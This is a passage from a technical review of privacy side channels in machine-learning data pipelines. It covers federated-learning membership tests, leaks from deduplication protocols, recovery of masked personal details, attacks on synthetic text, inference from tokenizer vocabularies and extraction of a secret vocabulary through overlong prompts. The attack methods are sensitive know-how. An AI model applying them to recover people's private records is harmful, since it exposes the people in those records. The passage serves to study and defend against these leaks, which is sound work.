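
### Detecting a participant in federated learning

In federated learning, the data stays with its owners, called clients, which may be phones or hospitals. A server sends them the current model, each client trains it on its own data and sends back an update, and the server averages the updates. Some systems also compare clients with each other, so the treatment of one client depends on another, much as deduplication makes the treatment of one web page depend on another.

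Debenedetti and colleagues attacked FoolsGold, a defence against an attacker who poses as many clients to corrupt the model. These fake clients tend to send similar updates, so FoolsGold in effect deduplicates clients by comparing their accumulated updates and reducing the influence of clients whose updates are too similar.

To learn whether a particular client is taking part, the attacker joins the training with data similar to that client's. If the target is taking part, FoolsGold suppresses both clients' updates, and the model doesn't improve on the attacker's data. If the target isn't, the attacker's updates count as usual, and the loss on that data falls. As in the attack on deduplicated images, the attacker tests for the effect of their own data.

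The experiment used photographs of five people from a public collection of faces. Each of five clients had 90 images, 80% of them of one person. The attacker joined in round 20 with 50 other photographs of the person most common in the target client's images, and compared the average loss over the 15 rounds before joining with the average over the 15 rounds after. This detected the target's presence with 85% accuracy. An attacker who did not use the side channel reached 67.5%, even with a cutoff set from the experiment's own results.

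Debenedetti and colleagues tested only two target clients and repeated each experiment ten times. If they tested each run with the target present and absent, they got 34 of 40 guesses right with the side channel and 27 of 40 without it. Chance could plausibly explain that difference.

The setting also helped the attacker, because a different person dominated each client's data. In a network of thousands of phones, another client might resemble the target closely enough to trigger the suppression, and the attacker would wrongly conclude that the target was there. The experiment used an image classifier, so it doesn't show whether the attack would work on a language model.

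### Removing duplicates across clients

Federated clients may hold the same text, such as a letter that two hospitals both received. Each client can deduplicate its own records, but clients must exchange some information to find copies held by others. Several protocols do this without revealing records that only one client holds. However, each client must still learn which of its records are duplicates, so it can use the protocol as a membership test on other clients' data.

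*Privacy-Preserving Data Deduplication for Enhancing Federated Learning of Language Models (Extended Version)* (Abadi, Dasu and Sarkar, 2024) introduced a deduplication protocol called EP-MPD. It uses private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the items two parties share without revealing the rest. In the faster of its two variants, clients encrypt their records with keys agreed on in pairs, and a third party looks for matches among the encrypted records, which it cannot read. Clients first compare records in pairs, and the lower-numbered client deletes its copy of anything they share. The pairs then combine into groups of four, where each pair compares its records with the other's, and the groups keep combining until all the clients are covered. When the researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on data with 10% to 30% artificial duplicates, deduplication cut perplexity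 by up to 19.6% and training time by up to 28%.

*FedRW* (Ye, Luo et al., 2025) keeps duplicates but gives them less weight in training. Each pair of clients finds its shared records without a third party and exchanges the number of copies each client holds. Each copy of a record with n copies across all clients gets a weight of about 1/ln(n + 1). Ten copies together therefore have about 2.9 times the weight of a unique record, so this method probably reduces memorization less than deletion would.

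*Deduplication-while-Training* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents DwT-FL, the newest of these systems, which is designed for clients that join late or lose their connection. A key server helps each client turn its records into coded tags, and identical records get identical tags. The client sends the tags to a second server, which answers "TRAIN" or "DEDUP" for each. The first client to claim a record trains on it, and the others keep their copies in reserve in case that client disconnects.

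| Protocol | What a client learns about each of its records | What a third party or server learns |
|---|---|---|
| EP-MPD, faster variant | Whether another client has it, and which one | How many records each pair of clients shares |
| EP-MPD, slower variant | The same | How many records each client has |
| FedRW | The same, and how many copies the other client has | No third party involved |
| DwT-FL | Whether another client has already claimed it | Which clients hold each tag |

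A client can misuse these answers by adding guesses to its own records. In the earlier example of a patient form with an unknown diagnosis, a client in EP-MPD could enter 20 versions of the form, one for each possible diagnosis, instead of planting strings and waiting for training to finish. The protocol would mark the correct version as a duplicate and identify the hospital that holds it. Abadi and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol reveals who shares a record. Their security proof assumes that clients follow the protocol's instructions, but a client can follow them and still include invented records.

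The main obstacle is that the guess has to match the whole record exactly. Wang and colleagues note that developers could replace exact matching in DwT-FL with approximate matching. This would find more duplicates but would also make guessing easier.

DwT-FL reveals less to clients than the other two protocols because it doesn't name the other owner of a duplicate record. But its support for late arrivals lets an attacker test guesses about other clients' records more reliably. When clients join together, an attacker may get "TRAIN" for a record that another client also holds, because the attacker claimed it first. An attacker who joins after the others have claimed their records gets "DEDUP" for every correct guess and "TRAIN" for the rest. If a "DEDUP" later changes to "TRAIN", the client that was training on the record has probably disconnected, and an attacker who knows which client went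 offline can work out who holds the record.

The server in DwT-FL also keeps a list of owners for each tag. It can't read the records, but a single client could help it test a guess by getting the guessed record's tag from the key server. The server could then look up every owner of that record. Wang and colleagues rule this out by assuming that clients are honest and that neither they nor the key server collude with the main server. They measured speed, finding that recovery from disconnections took up to 93% less time, but did not test for leaks.

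### The precedent in cloud storage

Cloud storage services that skip uploading files they already hold had the same problem more than a decade earlier. Harnik, Pinkas and Shulman-Peleg (2010), in *Side Channels in Cloud Services*, warned that deduplicating across users this way has serious privacy implications. In a later talk, *Security and Deduplication in the Cloud*, Harnik (2011) listed three uses for the leak: learning about other users' files, recovering a file that the attacker only partly knows, and letting malicious software communicate secretly with its operator. The second use is the attack on the patient form, in which the attacker tries each possible version and sees which one the service already has.

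Halevi, Harnik and colleagues (2011), in *Proofs of Ownership in Remote Storage Systems*, found a more serious flaw in services that identified files by their hash. An attacker who knew only the hash of someone else's file could gain access to the file itself. A service can prevent this by making users prove that they have the file. Wang and colleagues suggest similar proofs for DwT-FL, to catch clients that lie about which records they hold. But the proofs would not stop guessing, because an attacker who has written out 20 versions of a form could prove possession of each one.

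Making the answers less reliable would address guessing more directly. *Side channels in deduplication* (Armknecht, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) analyses this as a trade-off between leakage and efficiency. A storage service can sometimes request a file that it already has, which wastes bandwidth but makes a request weaker evidence that the file is new. A federated server could likewise sometimes answer "TRAIN" for a record that another client has already claimed. This would cause some repeated training, which would bring back some of the memorization that deduplication is meant to prevent.

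## Experiments on removing personal details and rewriting text

Masking personal details one page at a time doesn't create the dependence between pages that makes deduplication leak, but the details can still leak afterwards. In the experiments so far, they leaked through ordinary memorization because the model was trained on either the original text or details that the masking or rewriting left in place.

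### Finding and masking details

The simplest tools for removing personal details search for fixed patterns, such as the layout of a phone number. *Redacting Personal Data (2026)* notes that they are fast and work well for email addresses and phone numbers but can't recognize unfamiliar names. To find names, developers use neural networks trained on text with hand-labelled people, places and organizations. These networks depend on their training language, and *PRvL (2025)* found that one trained on English performed poorly on Spanish. Language models can find details that both methods miss. The program then replaces each detail with a placeholder, such as PERSON.

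Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured the accuracy of Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft. They added invented personal details to medical and legal conversations and checked what the tool masked. The results were the same for both kinds of conversation:

| Type of detail | Share of real details masked | Share of masked items that were real details |
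|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% |
| Phone number | 99% | 99% |
| Person's name | 100% | 69% |
| Date | 100% | 13% |
| Location | 62% | 56% |

The tool mislabeled many medication quantities as dates and masked them. It also missed more than a third of locations, and one missed mention can be enough to reveal the place. If a text mentions a city three times and the misses are independent, the tool masks all three mentions only 24% of the time.

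Even after perfect masking, the surrounding text may still identify a person. For example, a village chess club has only one secretary, so a page about the secretary may identify them without their name and number. *SurrogateShield* (2026) cites privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, date of birth and gender can together single out 87% of Americans. *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical record in which OpenAI's Privacy Filter masked the name, address and social security number but left the date of birth, the sex and a long list of illnesses. Because the remaining details can identify people, *RAT-Bench* (2026) scores masking tools by how often an attacker can still work out who a text is about.

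Some developers replace personal details with realistic false ones instead of placeholders, which makes any real detail they missed harder to spot. Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025) pretrained medical models on both kinds of text in *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*. In a test reported in *SurrogateShield*, the language model Claude tried to recover the originals from 100 altered messages and recovered none, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

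Masking personal details before deduplication, as JD.com does, could make the deduplication side channel easier to exploit. Pages that differ only in a masked phone number then count as copies, so an attacker who didn't know the number on a page could still test whether the developer had collected that page. The test wouldn't reveal the number. This follows from the order of the steps, but nobody appears to have tested it.

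### Recovering masked details

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on private text and publishes a masked copy of that text. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R*, showed how an attacker can use the model to fill in the masks. The attacker asks the model 40 times to write out the text without them, collects the names and places it suggests, and ranks each candidate by

L / (L₀ + b) − 1

where L is the model's loss with the candidate in place, L₀ is the loss of the public model that the developer started from, and b is a constant chosen for each type of model. The lowest score wins. With b = 2, a candidate "New York" with losses of 1.1 and 1.2 scores −0.66, and "Boston" with losses of 1.2 and 2.0 scores −0.70. Boston wins because fine-tuning lowered its loss more, which suggests that it was in the private text.

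The first-ranked candidate was right for 11% to 33% of masks, depending on the model and the dataset, compared with 4% to 19% for the best earlier method. But the developer in this scenario masked only the published file and trained on the unmasked originals, so the attack recovers what the model memorized from them.

Furukawa and Oprea also attacked models trained on unmasked text, and measured how much of the attacker's success was guesswork. Given the masked medical record and 50 guesses, their attacker found the right city 22.6% of the time, compared with 8.0% using the same model before fine-tuning. The rates were 20.8% and 9.0% for email addresses, and 2.6% and 0% for dates of birth. The differences are due to memorization. A model trained on fully masked text should stay near the lower figures, because the details were never in its fine-tuning data.

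The researchers trained models on text masked by Presidio and evaluated how useful those models were, but did not measure how well the attack worked on them. The models often answered with placeholders when a task required a real name or address. They avoided placeholders in 64.3% of the medical exchanges that needed personal details and 84.8% of the legal ones.

Zhao and colleagues attacked models trained on masked text, but the secrets were drug names, which the filter was not designed to find. They generated 5,000 fictional patient records and added 100 more, each of which listed an invented drug such as "Mabsartinib" and appeared between 1 and 64 times. They masked names, addresses and account numbers with OpenAI's filter and fine-tuned two open models on the result. They then gave each model an original record up to the drug's name and calculated how likely the model was to continue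 with that name.

For the smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, masking reduced this probability from 16% to 7% for drugs that appeared once, and from 99% to 94% for drugs that appeared 64 times. This is ordinary memorization of text that the filter did not change. Masking removed the patient's name from beside the drug, but someone who knows the rest of a patient's record could still use the model to learn the drug.

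### When one person's details affect another's

Adding or deleting one person's details can change what a model reveals about other people. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025). They inserted real email addresses from the energy company Enron into Wikipedia text, each only once, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They then prompted the model with 25,000 snippets of web text and searched its output for the addresses.

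One experiment tested the effect of adding people by training ten models on growing shares of the addresses, from 10% to 100%. The model trained on all the addresses revealed 283, and the one trained on half revealed 57. Some of the increase came from the new addresses, but the old ones leaked more too. The model trained on the full set revealed more than seven times as many addresses from the smallest set as the model trained on only that set.

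In 41 of 45 comparisons, addresses in a smaller set leaked more from a model trained on a larger set than from the model trained on the smaller set. These comparisons reuse the same ten models, so they are weaker evidence than 45 independent tests. The cause is also uncertain. A model trained on more addresses may leak each one more because it writes addresses more often, not because it memorized them better.

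Later training can also expose an address that the model did not reveal at first. Borkar and colleagues found 177 such cases. When they removed text that overlapped with the names in these addresses from the later training data and retrained the model, all but 10 stayed hidden. Any change to the data might have hidden some of them, so a separate test on four addresses compared the targeted removal with a fresh sample of later data. The model revealed the address about 36% of the time with the fresh sample and 6% of the time after the removal, which suggests that the overlapping text was the main cause.

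Deleting people's details had a similar effect. The researchers removed every address that the model had revealed, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the same prompts. The prompts revealed new addresses, and it took four rounds before they revealed no more. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Retraining without deleting anything exposed fewer, so chance differences between training runs do not explain the result. The newly exposed addresses had been among the easiest for the first model to predict, so they were probably already close to leaking.

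Carlini, Papernot and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in image classifiers (*The Privacy Onion Effect*, 2022). They used the LiRA membership attack to measure how easily an attacker could identify each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, then removed the 5,000 most exposed and trained new models on the rest. Before the removal, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 1.5% of members overall but only 0.1% of those among the 45,000 less exposed images. The researchers expected the rate for these images to stay at 0.1% after the removal, but it rose to 0.6%. Removing 5,000 random images instead left the attack about as successful as before.

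The effect depended mostly on similar images. An unusual image is harder to identify when the training set also contains a few similar, more unusual ones, and removing those makes it easier to identify. For one image, removing ten carefully chosen similar images raised the attack's accuracy from 66% to 81%.

Deduplication can expose images in the same way. For the five images whose exposure rose most after deduplication, removing one or two duplicates of each was enough to explain the change. This doesn't mean developers should add duplicates to protect people. Carlini and colleagues point out that if an image and its copy always enter the training set together, the attacker's task is easier, because the model trains on either two copies or none.

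The ripple and onion effects are changes in what a model memorizes, so neither is strictly a side channel. However, an attacker might use deletion as one. Carlini and colleagues suggest that someone could ask a developer to delete records chosen to make a particular target easier to identify. The attacker would need the right to request those deletions and a way to work out which records were protecting the target.

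### Generating synthetic text

A developer can fine-tune a language model on private text, have it generate new text of the same kind, and share or train on only the generated text, instead of masking the original. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary’s Echo*, tested what an attacker can learn from the generated text alone. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on film reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences. They added a random half of 1,000 test texts to each dataset, usually repeating each text 12 times. They then generated as many synthetic texts as there were originals.

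The attacker counts how often each word follows another in the synthetic text. If C(v, w) is the number of times that w follows v, C(v) is the number of times that v occurs and V is the number of distinct words, the estimated probability of w after v is

(C(v, w) + 1) / (C(v) + V)

The attacker scores a test text by multiplying these probabilities for all its word pairs. The attacker then divides this score by the average score from four shadow models' synthetic text, so that a text made of common phrases doesn't look like a member. The researchers trained the shadow models on the same private dataset, which a real attacker would rarely have.

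| Private data | AUC from synthetic text alone | AUC with access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.77 | 1.00 |

These are the best results from synthetic text for each dataset, alongside results for the same test texts when the attacker could query the model. A test text had to occur 8 to 16 times as often in the private data to be as exposed through synthetic text as through the model.

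The synthetic text rarely copied long passages. In one test with 50-word texts, an average of 29.6 word pairs from each text appeared somewhere in the synthetic data if the model had trained on that text, and 28.0 if it had not. Eight-word sequences from the texts almost never appeared in either case. An attacker could therefore sometimes tell that a known text had been in the private data, but could not recover an unknown text from the synthetic data.

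Strange texts were the easiest to detect by querying the model, but the model seldom produced anything like them when asked for an ordinary review. For film reviews, the attack using synthetic text worked best on texts that began normally and ended strangely. An audit that plants only random-looking strings could therefore find a serious leak in the model but almost none in its synthetic text.

Fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 8 reduced the AUC to between 0.48 and 0.52. The texts in this test had an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.65 without protection, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears. Differential privacy barely affected the usefulness of the synthetic reviews. A classifier trained on the private ones was 91.6% accurate, compared with 91.5% for ordinary synthetic reviews and 92.3% for real ones.

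If a developer trains a second model on the synthetic text, the generator becomes part of that model's data preparation. But the leak starts with ordinary memorization, because the generator has to retain something about a private text before its output can reveal it.

### Rewriting records one at a time

A developer can also have an existing language model rewrite each record, without training that model on the records. Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of this on their patient records. In the first, the model paraphrased each record and kept every medical fact. In the second, it invented plausible replacements for any details rare enough to identify the patient.

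Unlike in the attack on synthetic text, the attacker could directly query the model fine-tuned on the rewritten records. The researchers ranked each real secret among 6,300 similar names that they had not planted, by the probability the model gave each name after the original record. This was not a membership test, since all 100 secret drugs were in the original data. Exposure is log₂(6,301 / rank), which is 12.6 for a secret that ranks first and would average about 1.4 with random guessing.

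| Preparation or training method | Mean exposure, Qwen3.5-4B | Secret ranked first, Qwen3.5-4B | Secret ranked first, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 12.2 | 86% | 73% |
| Masking | 12.2 | 87% | 68% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-5.5 | 6.9 | 12% | 4% |
| Rare details replaced by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.9 | 24% | 6% |
| Rare details replaced by GPT-5.5 | 2.2 | 5% | 1% |
| Differentially private training, ε = 8 | 1.7 | 0% | 0% |
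| No fine-tuning | 1.5 | 0% | 0% |

The result for plain paraphrasing may overstate how well it protects the records. The instruction was to keep every medical fact, so the drug names should usually have survived. But the attacker's prompt used the wording of the original record, while the model had trained on a paraphrase. An attacker who prompted the model in the style of the paraphrases might recover more.

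Replacing rare details addresses the leak more directly. When GPT-5.5 made the replacements, this worked almost as well as private training, and the resulting model was better at predicting new medical records. But replacing details carries no guarantee, and it changes the facts. In one example, GPT-5.5 changed a patient's age from 29 to 42 and replaced a history of heart bypass surgery with a different procedure. A model trained on such records could learn false links between illnesses and treatments.

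The model memorized what the rewriter had left in. Because the rewriter processed each record separately, this leak is not a side channel either. Repeated records increase the risk because the rewriter processes each copy separately and may miss the secret in any of them. If it missed a detail in 1% of attempts, independently each time, the detail would survive in at least one of 64 copies 47% of the time. Deduplicating before rewriting would reduce that to 1% for exact copies.

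## What released products reveal about their training data

In most experiments so far, researchers assembled the training data themselves, so they knew what was in it. Companies usually keep the data behind commercial products secret. Outsiders have drawn conclusions about it from published vocabularies and, in one case, from a filter on a model's output, but they can seldom check those conclusions.

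### Usernames in OpenAI's vocabularies

GPT-2's vocabulary has tokens for "SolidGoldMagikarp", "TheNitromeFan" and "RandomRedditorWithNo". Debenedetti and colleagues identify these as Reddit usernames, which probably occurred many times in GPT-2's training data. GPT-4's vocabulary has a token for "davidjl" with a space in front. The programmer Simon Willison suggests that it comes from davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts in a Reddit forum where people take turns counting upwards. Tokenizers commonly separate letters from digits, which would explain the missing "123".

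The controlled tests on tokenizers relied on the same effect, in which a rare string becomes a token because one source repeats it so often. Few other pages would have used these names thousands of times, so the tokens are good evidence that OpenAI built its tokenizers from text that included the counting forum or copies of it.

Tong and colleagues present "davidjl" as a case where a tokenizer could reveal that a model's training data included a user's posts. That inference is uncertain because, according to *Data Mixture Inference*, GPT-2's training text came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, not from Reddit's own threads. The usernames may have been on some of the linked pages, or OpenAI may have built the tokenizer from text that it did not use to train the model.

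Tong and colleagues also looked for signs that their attacks might work on commercial tokenizers, including OpenAI's o200k and DeepSeek-R1's. They compared the first 120,000 tokens of each vocabulary. The most similar pair, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3, had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.385, meaning they shared about 66,700 tokens. The order of the merges also differed widely.

The paper concludes that real vocabularies contain many distinctive tokens of the kind its attacks need. But in its experiments, a distinctive token was one that depended on a particular website. Two commercial vocabularies can differ for broader reasons, such as the amount of Chinese or code in the text, or the rules for splitting it into words. The comparison doesn't show how many of the differences come from single websites.

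### Spam in the vocabulary of GPT-4o and GPT-5

OpenAI introduced the o200k vocabulary with GPT-4o in 2024, and Chinese speakers soon noticed that it contained phrases from gambling and pornography sites. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), six experts labelled all of the roughly 1,660 tokens with more than two Chinese characters. They judged 773 to be "polluted", meaning undesirable, uncommon or useless in ordinary Chinese. Of these, 459 concerned online gambling and 219 were adult content.

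The researchers then trained a language model to label the tokens in other vocabularies, giving it Google results for each token because many look innocent. For example, one token translates as "green grass" but is the name of a pornographic app.

| Vocabulary | Polluted long Chinese tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.7% |
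| Qwen 2 to Qwen 3 | 48 | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.8% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 0% |

People labelled OpenAI's newer vocabulary and a model labelled most of the others, so the counts are not strictly comparable. The definition is also broad and includes phrases such as "watch online". But gambling and adult content alone make up 41% of o200k's long Chinese tokens, and neither problem could explain a gap this large.

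Zhang and colleagues suggest that the zero for GPT-4 may indicate clean training data. A simpler explanation is that its tokenizer was trained on almost no Chinese. *Data Mixture Inference* estimates that Chinese made up 0.0% of the tokenizer's training data, and with so little Chinese text, few long Chinese phrases of any kind would have become tokens.

Some of the spam may have come from ordinary websites. In mC4, a public multilingual web corpus, Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news page with mostly normal content but gambling phrases at the top and bottom. One phrase that is also an OpenAI token appeared 67 times on the page. A filter that judged the page by its main text could easily have kept it.

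### Whether the model trained on the same text

OpenAI has continued to use this vocabulary. *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's report on its open-weight models, describes their tokenizer as o200k with extra tokens for formatting chats, 201,088 tokens in total. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-5 uses the same vocabulary. The spam tokens in these models therefore come from text that OpenAI collected for GPT-4o or earlier, so they aren't evidence of what is in GPT-5's training data.

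Some developers use another company's tokenizer. Tong and colleagues give the example of ChatGLM, a Chinese model that uses OpenAI's tokenizer. An attack on that tokenizer would reveal information about OpenAI's data, not ChatGLM's. A developer that builds a tokenizer for its own model may still filter the text again before training the model. A string in a vocabulary therefore doesn't prove that the model trained on the string's source.

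An outsider can test whether a model trained on a phrase by asking the model about it. A model processes a token as a single unit and doesn't receive the characters inside it, so it is unlikely to explain a rare token correctly unless the token occurred in its training data. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tests GPT-5 and gpt-oss this way. Its author selected about 50 Chinese tokens and asked each model four times to translate them and name the language.

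GPT-5 answered correctly all four times for a little over a third of the tokens, including some from adult websites. This is reasonable evidence that those phrases were in its training data. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-5 on the websites themselves, because the phrases also occur elsewhere, such as in lists of words to block. Models tended to recognize the phrases with more search results on GitHub, the code-hosting site, where such lists are common. Wrong answers are harder to interpret, since models often behave oddly when given rare tokens.

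The author chose the tokens by the size of their gpt-oss embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. A commenter objected that embedding size is not conclusive by itself because many factors affect it. The objection applies to the post's conclusions from embedding sizes, but not to the translation test, which used the sizes only to choose which tokens to ask about.

### Estimating how common a phrase was

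Tong and colleagues' Frequency Estimation attack uses the positions of tokens in a vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues also used token positions, to estimate how much spam a corpus contained. Zhang and colleagues trained tokenizers on open corpora, plotted each token's frequency against its position, and fitted a middle line with upper and lower limits. They could then convert a token's position in another vocabulary into a likely frequency.

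The method was tested by fitting the limits on one corpus and applying them to another. In most cases, at least 96% of the spam tokens had frequencies within the limits. For Dolma, an open English corpus, limits from the other corpora were right only 60% to 69% of the time. The estimated share of polluted text in the Chinese part of mC4 was 3.13%, and the true share was 2.14%. The method can therefore give a rough estimate of the amount of spam, though this estimate was too high by almost half.

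Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-4o, using the name of a Japanese adult-film performer, which is token 185,946. They estimated that the name made up 0.000085% of the text. Because the name takes up only a small part of a page, they concluded that related pages made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. As a check, they added such pages to the Pile at a rate of 0.5% and trained a tokenizer on the result. The name became token 181,497, close to its position in OpenAI's vocabulary.

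This check doesn't quite match the claim. The Pile is mostly English, so the related pages made up 0.5% of all the text, not 0.5% of the Chinese text. These two shares would be very different if OpenAI's tokenizer was trained on only a little Chinese.

The name probably occurs only slightly more often than a common Chinese word for "hello", although the paper reports that it appears about 2.6 times as often. "Hello" is token 188,633, close to the name's position in the vocabulary, so the two should have similar frequencies. The formula multiplies each frequency by the token's length, and the name has five characters while "hello" has two, which alone gives a ratio of 2.5. The reported 2.6 is therefore probably the ratio of how much text each takes up, though it would still be striking for the name to be about as common as the greeting.

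Zhang and colleagues say they can't verify their figures for GPT-4o. The figures also describe the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text OpenAI used to train the model.

### Data mixture inference

*Data Mixture Inference* uses the order of a tokenizer's merges to estimate the proportions of languages and types of text in its training data. Each merge shows which pair of tokens was the most frequent at that point, which limits what the mixture could have been.

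Suppose a tokenizer learned only from English and computer code, and English made up a share *a* of the text. An outsider takes equal samples of English and code and counts three pairs:

| Pair | Count in English | Count in code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 5 |
| i + n | 16 | 8 |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 20 |

If the tokenizer's first merge is "t" and "h", that pair must have been at least as frequent as the semicolon pair:

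30a + 5(1 − a) ≥ 20(1 − a), so a ≥ 1/3

If the next merge is the semicolon pair, it must have been at least as frequent as "i" and "n":

20(1 − a) ≥ 16a + 8(1 − a), so a ≤ 3/7

Two merges are enough to show that English made up 33% to 43% of the text. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon and a line break, which suggests that OpenAI's training data included a lot of code.

With n categories in shares α₁ to αₙ, every merge m gives one inequality for each competing pair p:

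α₁c₁(m) + … + αₙcₙ(m) ≥ α₁c₁(p) + … + αₙcₙ(p)

Here cᵢ(m) is the number of times that pair m occurs in the sample of category i after all the earlier merges. The outsider's samples are not the tokenizer's real training text, so some of the inequalities will contradict each other. The method therefore allows each inequality to fail by some amount and looks for the shares that minimize the total of these amounts. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that software can solve exactly.

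The full program would have tens of billions of inequalities. The solver starts with a guess, finds the inequalities that the guess violates, solves the program using only those, and repeats until it finds no new violations. This can take up to a day for a commercial tokenizer.

The researchers tested the method on tokenizers that they had trained on known mixtures, with 100 tokenizers for each type of mixture. They report the mean squared error, and its square root gives a typical error for each category's share:

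| What the tokenizer learned from | Typical error in each share |
|---|---|
| 10 languages | 0.015 percentage points |
| 5 programming languages | 0.06 points |
| Web pages, books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia | 1.3 points |
| 10 languages, with the wrong kind of sample | 1.7 points |

Languages are the easiest to separate because they have different words. Books and web pages in English mostly use the same words at slightly different rates, so they are harder to tell apart.

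The last row is the best guide to how the method performs on commercial tokenizers. For this test, the researchers trained tokenizers on web pages but took their samples from Wikipedia. The error grew more than a hundredfold but stayed far below the 12 points expected from random guessing. Outsiders don't know what kind of web pages OpenAI used for its tokenizer, so errors of a percentage point or two seem likely, and they could be larger for types of English text.

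### What the estimates say about commercial tokenizers

These estimates date from 2024:

| Tokenizer | Code | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 28% | 39% |
| Llama 3, added merges only | 30% | 21% | 48% |
| Claude 1 and 2 | 57% | 39% | 4% |

OpenAI had presented GPT-4o as better at languages other than English, and the estimates are consistent with that claim. They suggest that 68 languages each made up at least 0.1% of the text used to train the tokenizer. The largest were French, Russian and Spanish, at just under 3% each. Later OpenAI models use the same vocabulary, so the estimates also apply to GPT-5's tokenizer, though not to the data used to train GPT-5 itself.

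Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by copying the 100,000 merges of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tokenizer and adding 27,744 of its own. The estimate covers only the added merges, and suggests that Meta wanted to improve the tokenizer mainly for languages other than English. It is not an estimate of Llama 3's training data, of which Meta said only that more than 5% was high-quality non-English text.

Anthropic published the tokenizer for Claude 1 and 2 but not the one for Claude 3, so outsiders could not repeat the analysis on the newer model. The small share of other languages in the older tokenizer would explain why Anthropic replaced it.

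In a few cases, developers have disclosed enough to check the estimates. OpenAI said it had filtered GPT-2's training text to English, and the method estimated that the text was 99.1% English. For the first Llama model, the languages Meta had named, plus code, made up 95.7% of the estimate. These results support the estimates for languages.

The estimates for types of English text are less convincing. The method estimated that books made up 23% of the text used to train the first Llama tokenizer and general web pages 11%. Meta had reported 4.5% books and 82% web pages for the model's training data. The researchers suggest that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture, mostly books, because books use more standard words. That is possible, but the method may also be wrong here. Llama's tokenizer starts from characters instead of bytes, which made the method much less accurate in a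 separate test. The method also estimated that books made up between 7% and 26% of the training text for every tokenizer, including GPT-2's, although OpenAI had not deliberately included books in GPT-2's data.

*Data Mixture Inference* estimates that Chinese made up 0.8% of the text used to train GPT-4o's tokenizer. If pages related to the adult-film performer had made up 0.5% of all the text, as in the check by Zhang and colleagues, they would have been more than 60% of the Chinese text, which is hard to believe. However, the 0.8% may also be wrong, because it relies on a sample of ordinary Chinese web pages, which would represent OpenAI's Chinese text poorly if much of that text was spam.

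*Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) describes mixture estimates as coarse, because they cover whole languages or sources, and asks whether vocabularies could support an estimate for every token. Such estimates would be more useful to someone interested in a particular name or website, but nobody outside the company could check them either.

Developers could try to prevent this kind of analysis by publishing less. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a model doesn't need the list of merges to split text, and that leaving it out would make attacks harder. But *Data Mixture Inference* points out that anyone can reconstruct the merges from a vocabulary listed in the order that BPE created the tokens, which is how developers usually number them. A developer would therefore have to shuffle the token numbers before training the model. This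 would hide the order but not the strings in the vocabulary, which are all that Tong and colleagues' strongest attack needs.

### Extracting a secret vocabulary

Keeping the vocabulary secret may not be enough either. Debenedetti and colleagues showed that an outsider can recover it by sending prompts that are too long for the model. A language model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, and some systems silently cut off the beginning of longer inputs. Whether the beginning is kept depends on how many tokens the rest of the prompt uses.

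The attacker writes "My favorite color is red", adds a long stretch of padding, and ends with "My favorite color is". If the whole prompt fits, the model answers "red". If it doesn't, the model never receives the first sentence and has to guess.

To test whether "th" is a token, the attacker repeats it as padding 768 times, which is three quarters of GPT-2's 1,024-token limit. If "th" is one token, the padding takes up 768 tokens and the model answers "red". If "t" and "h" are separate tokens, the padding takes up 1,536 tokens and pushes the first sentence out.

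BPE builds every token from two shorter ones, so the attacker can start with single bytes, test pairs of them, add each new token to the list, and repeat. Debenedetti and colleagues recovered GPT-2's whole vocabulary this way, including the Reddit usernames, in 819,869,857 queries. At a hundred queries a second, that would take about 95 days. The padding alone would total about 1.3 trillion tokens, because nearly every pair tested turns out to be two tokens. Newer models accept much longer inputs, which makes each query more expensive, and often have larger vocabularies, which would require more queries.

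Finding out how a model splits a particular text takes far fewer queries, because the attacker only has to test pairs that occur in it. For GPT-2, this took about 30,000 queries per megabyte of Wikipedia. An outsider could use this to check whether a company has copied another company's tokenizer, or whether a certain name is a token. If a service reports how many tokens each prompt contains, an outsider can get the same information without any padding.

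GPT-2's vocabulary was already public, so the experiment revealed nothing new about OpenAI's data. The researchers are more concerned about tokenizers built from private text with unusual words, such as medical records. Even if a hospital kept such a vocabulary secret, its model could still reveal part of it.

### GitHub Copilot's filter

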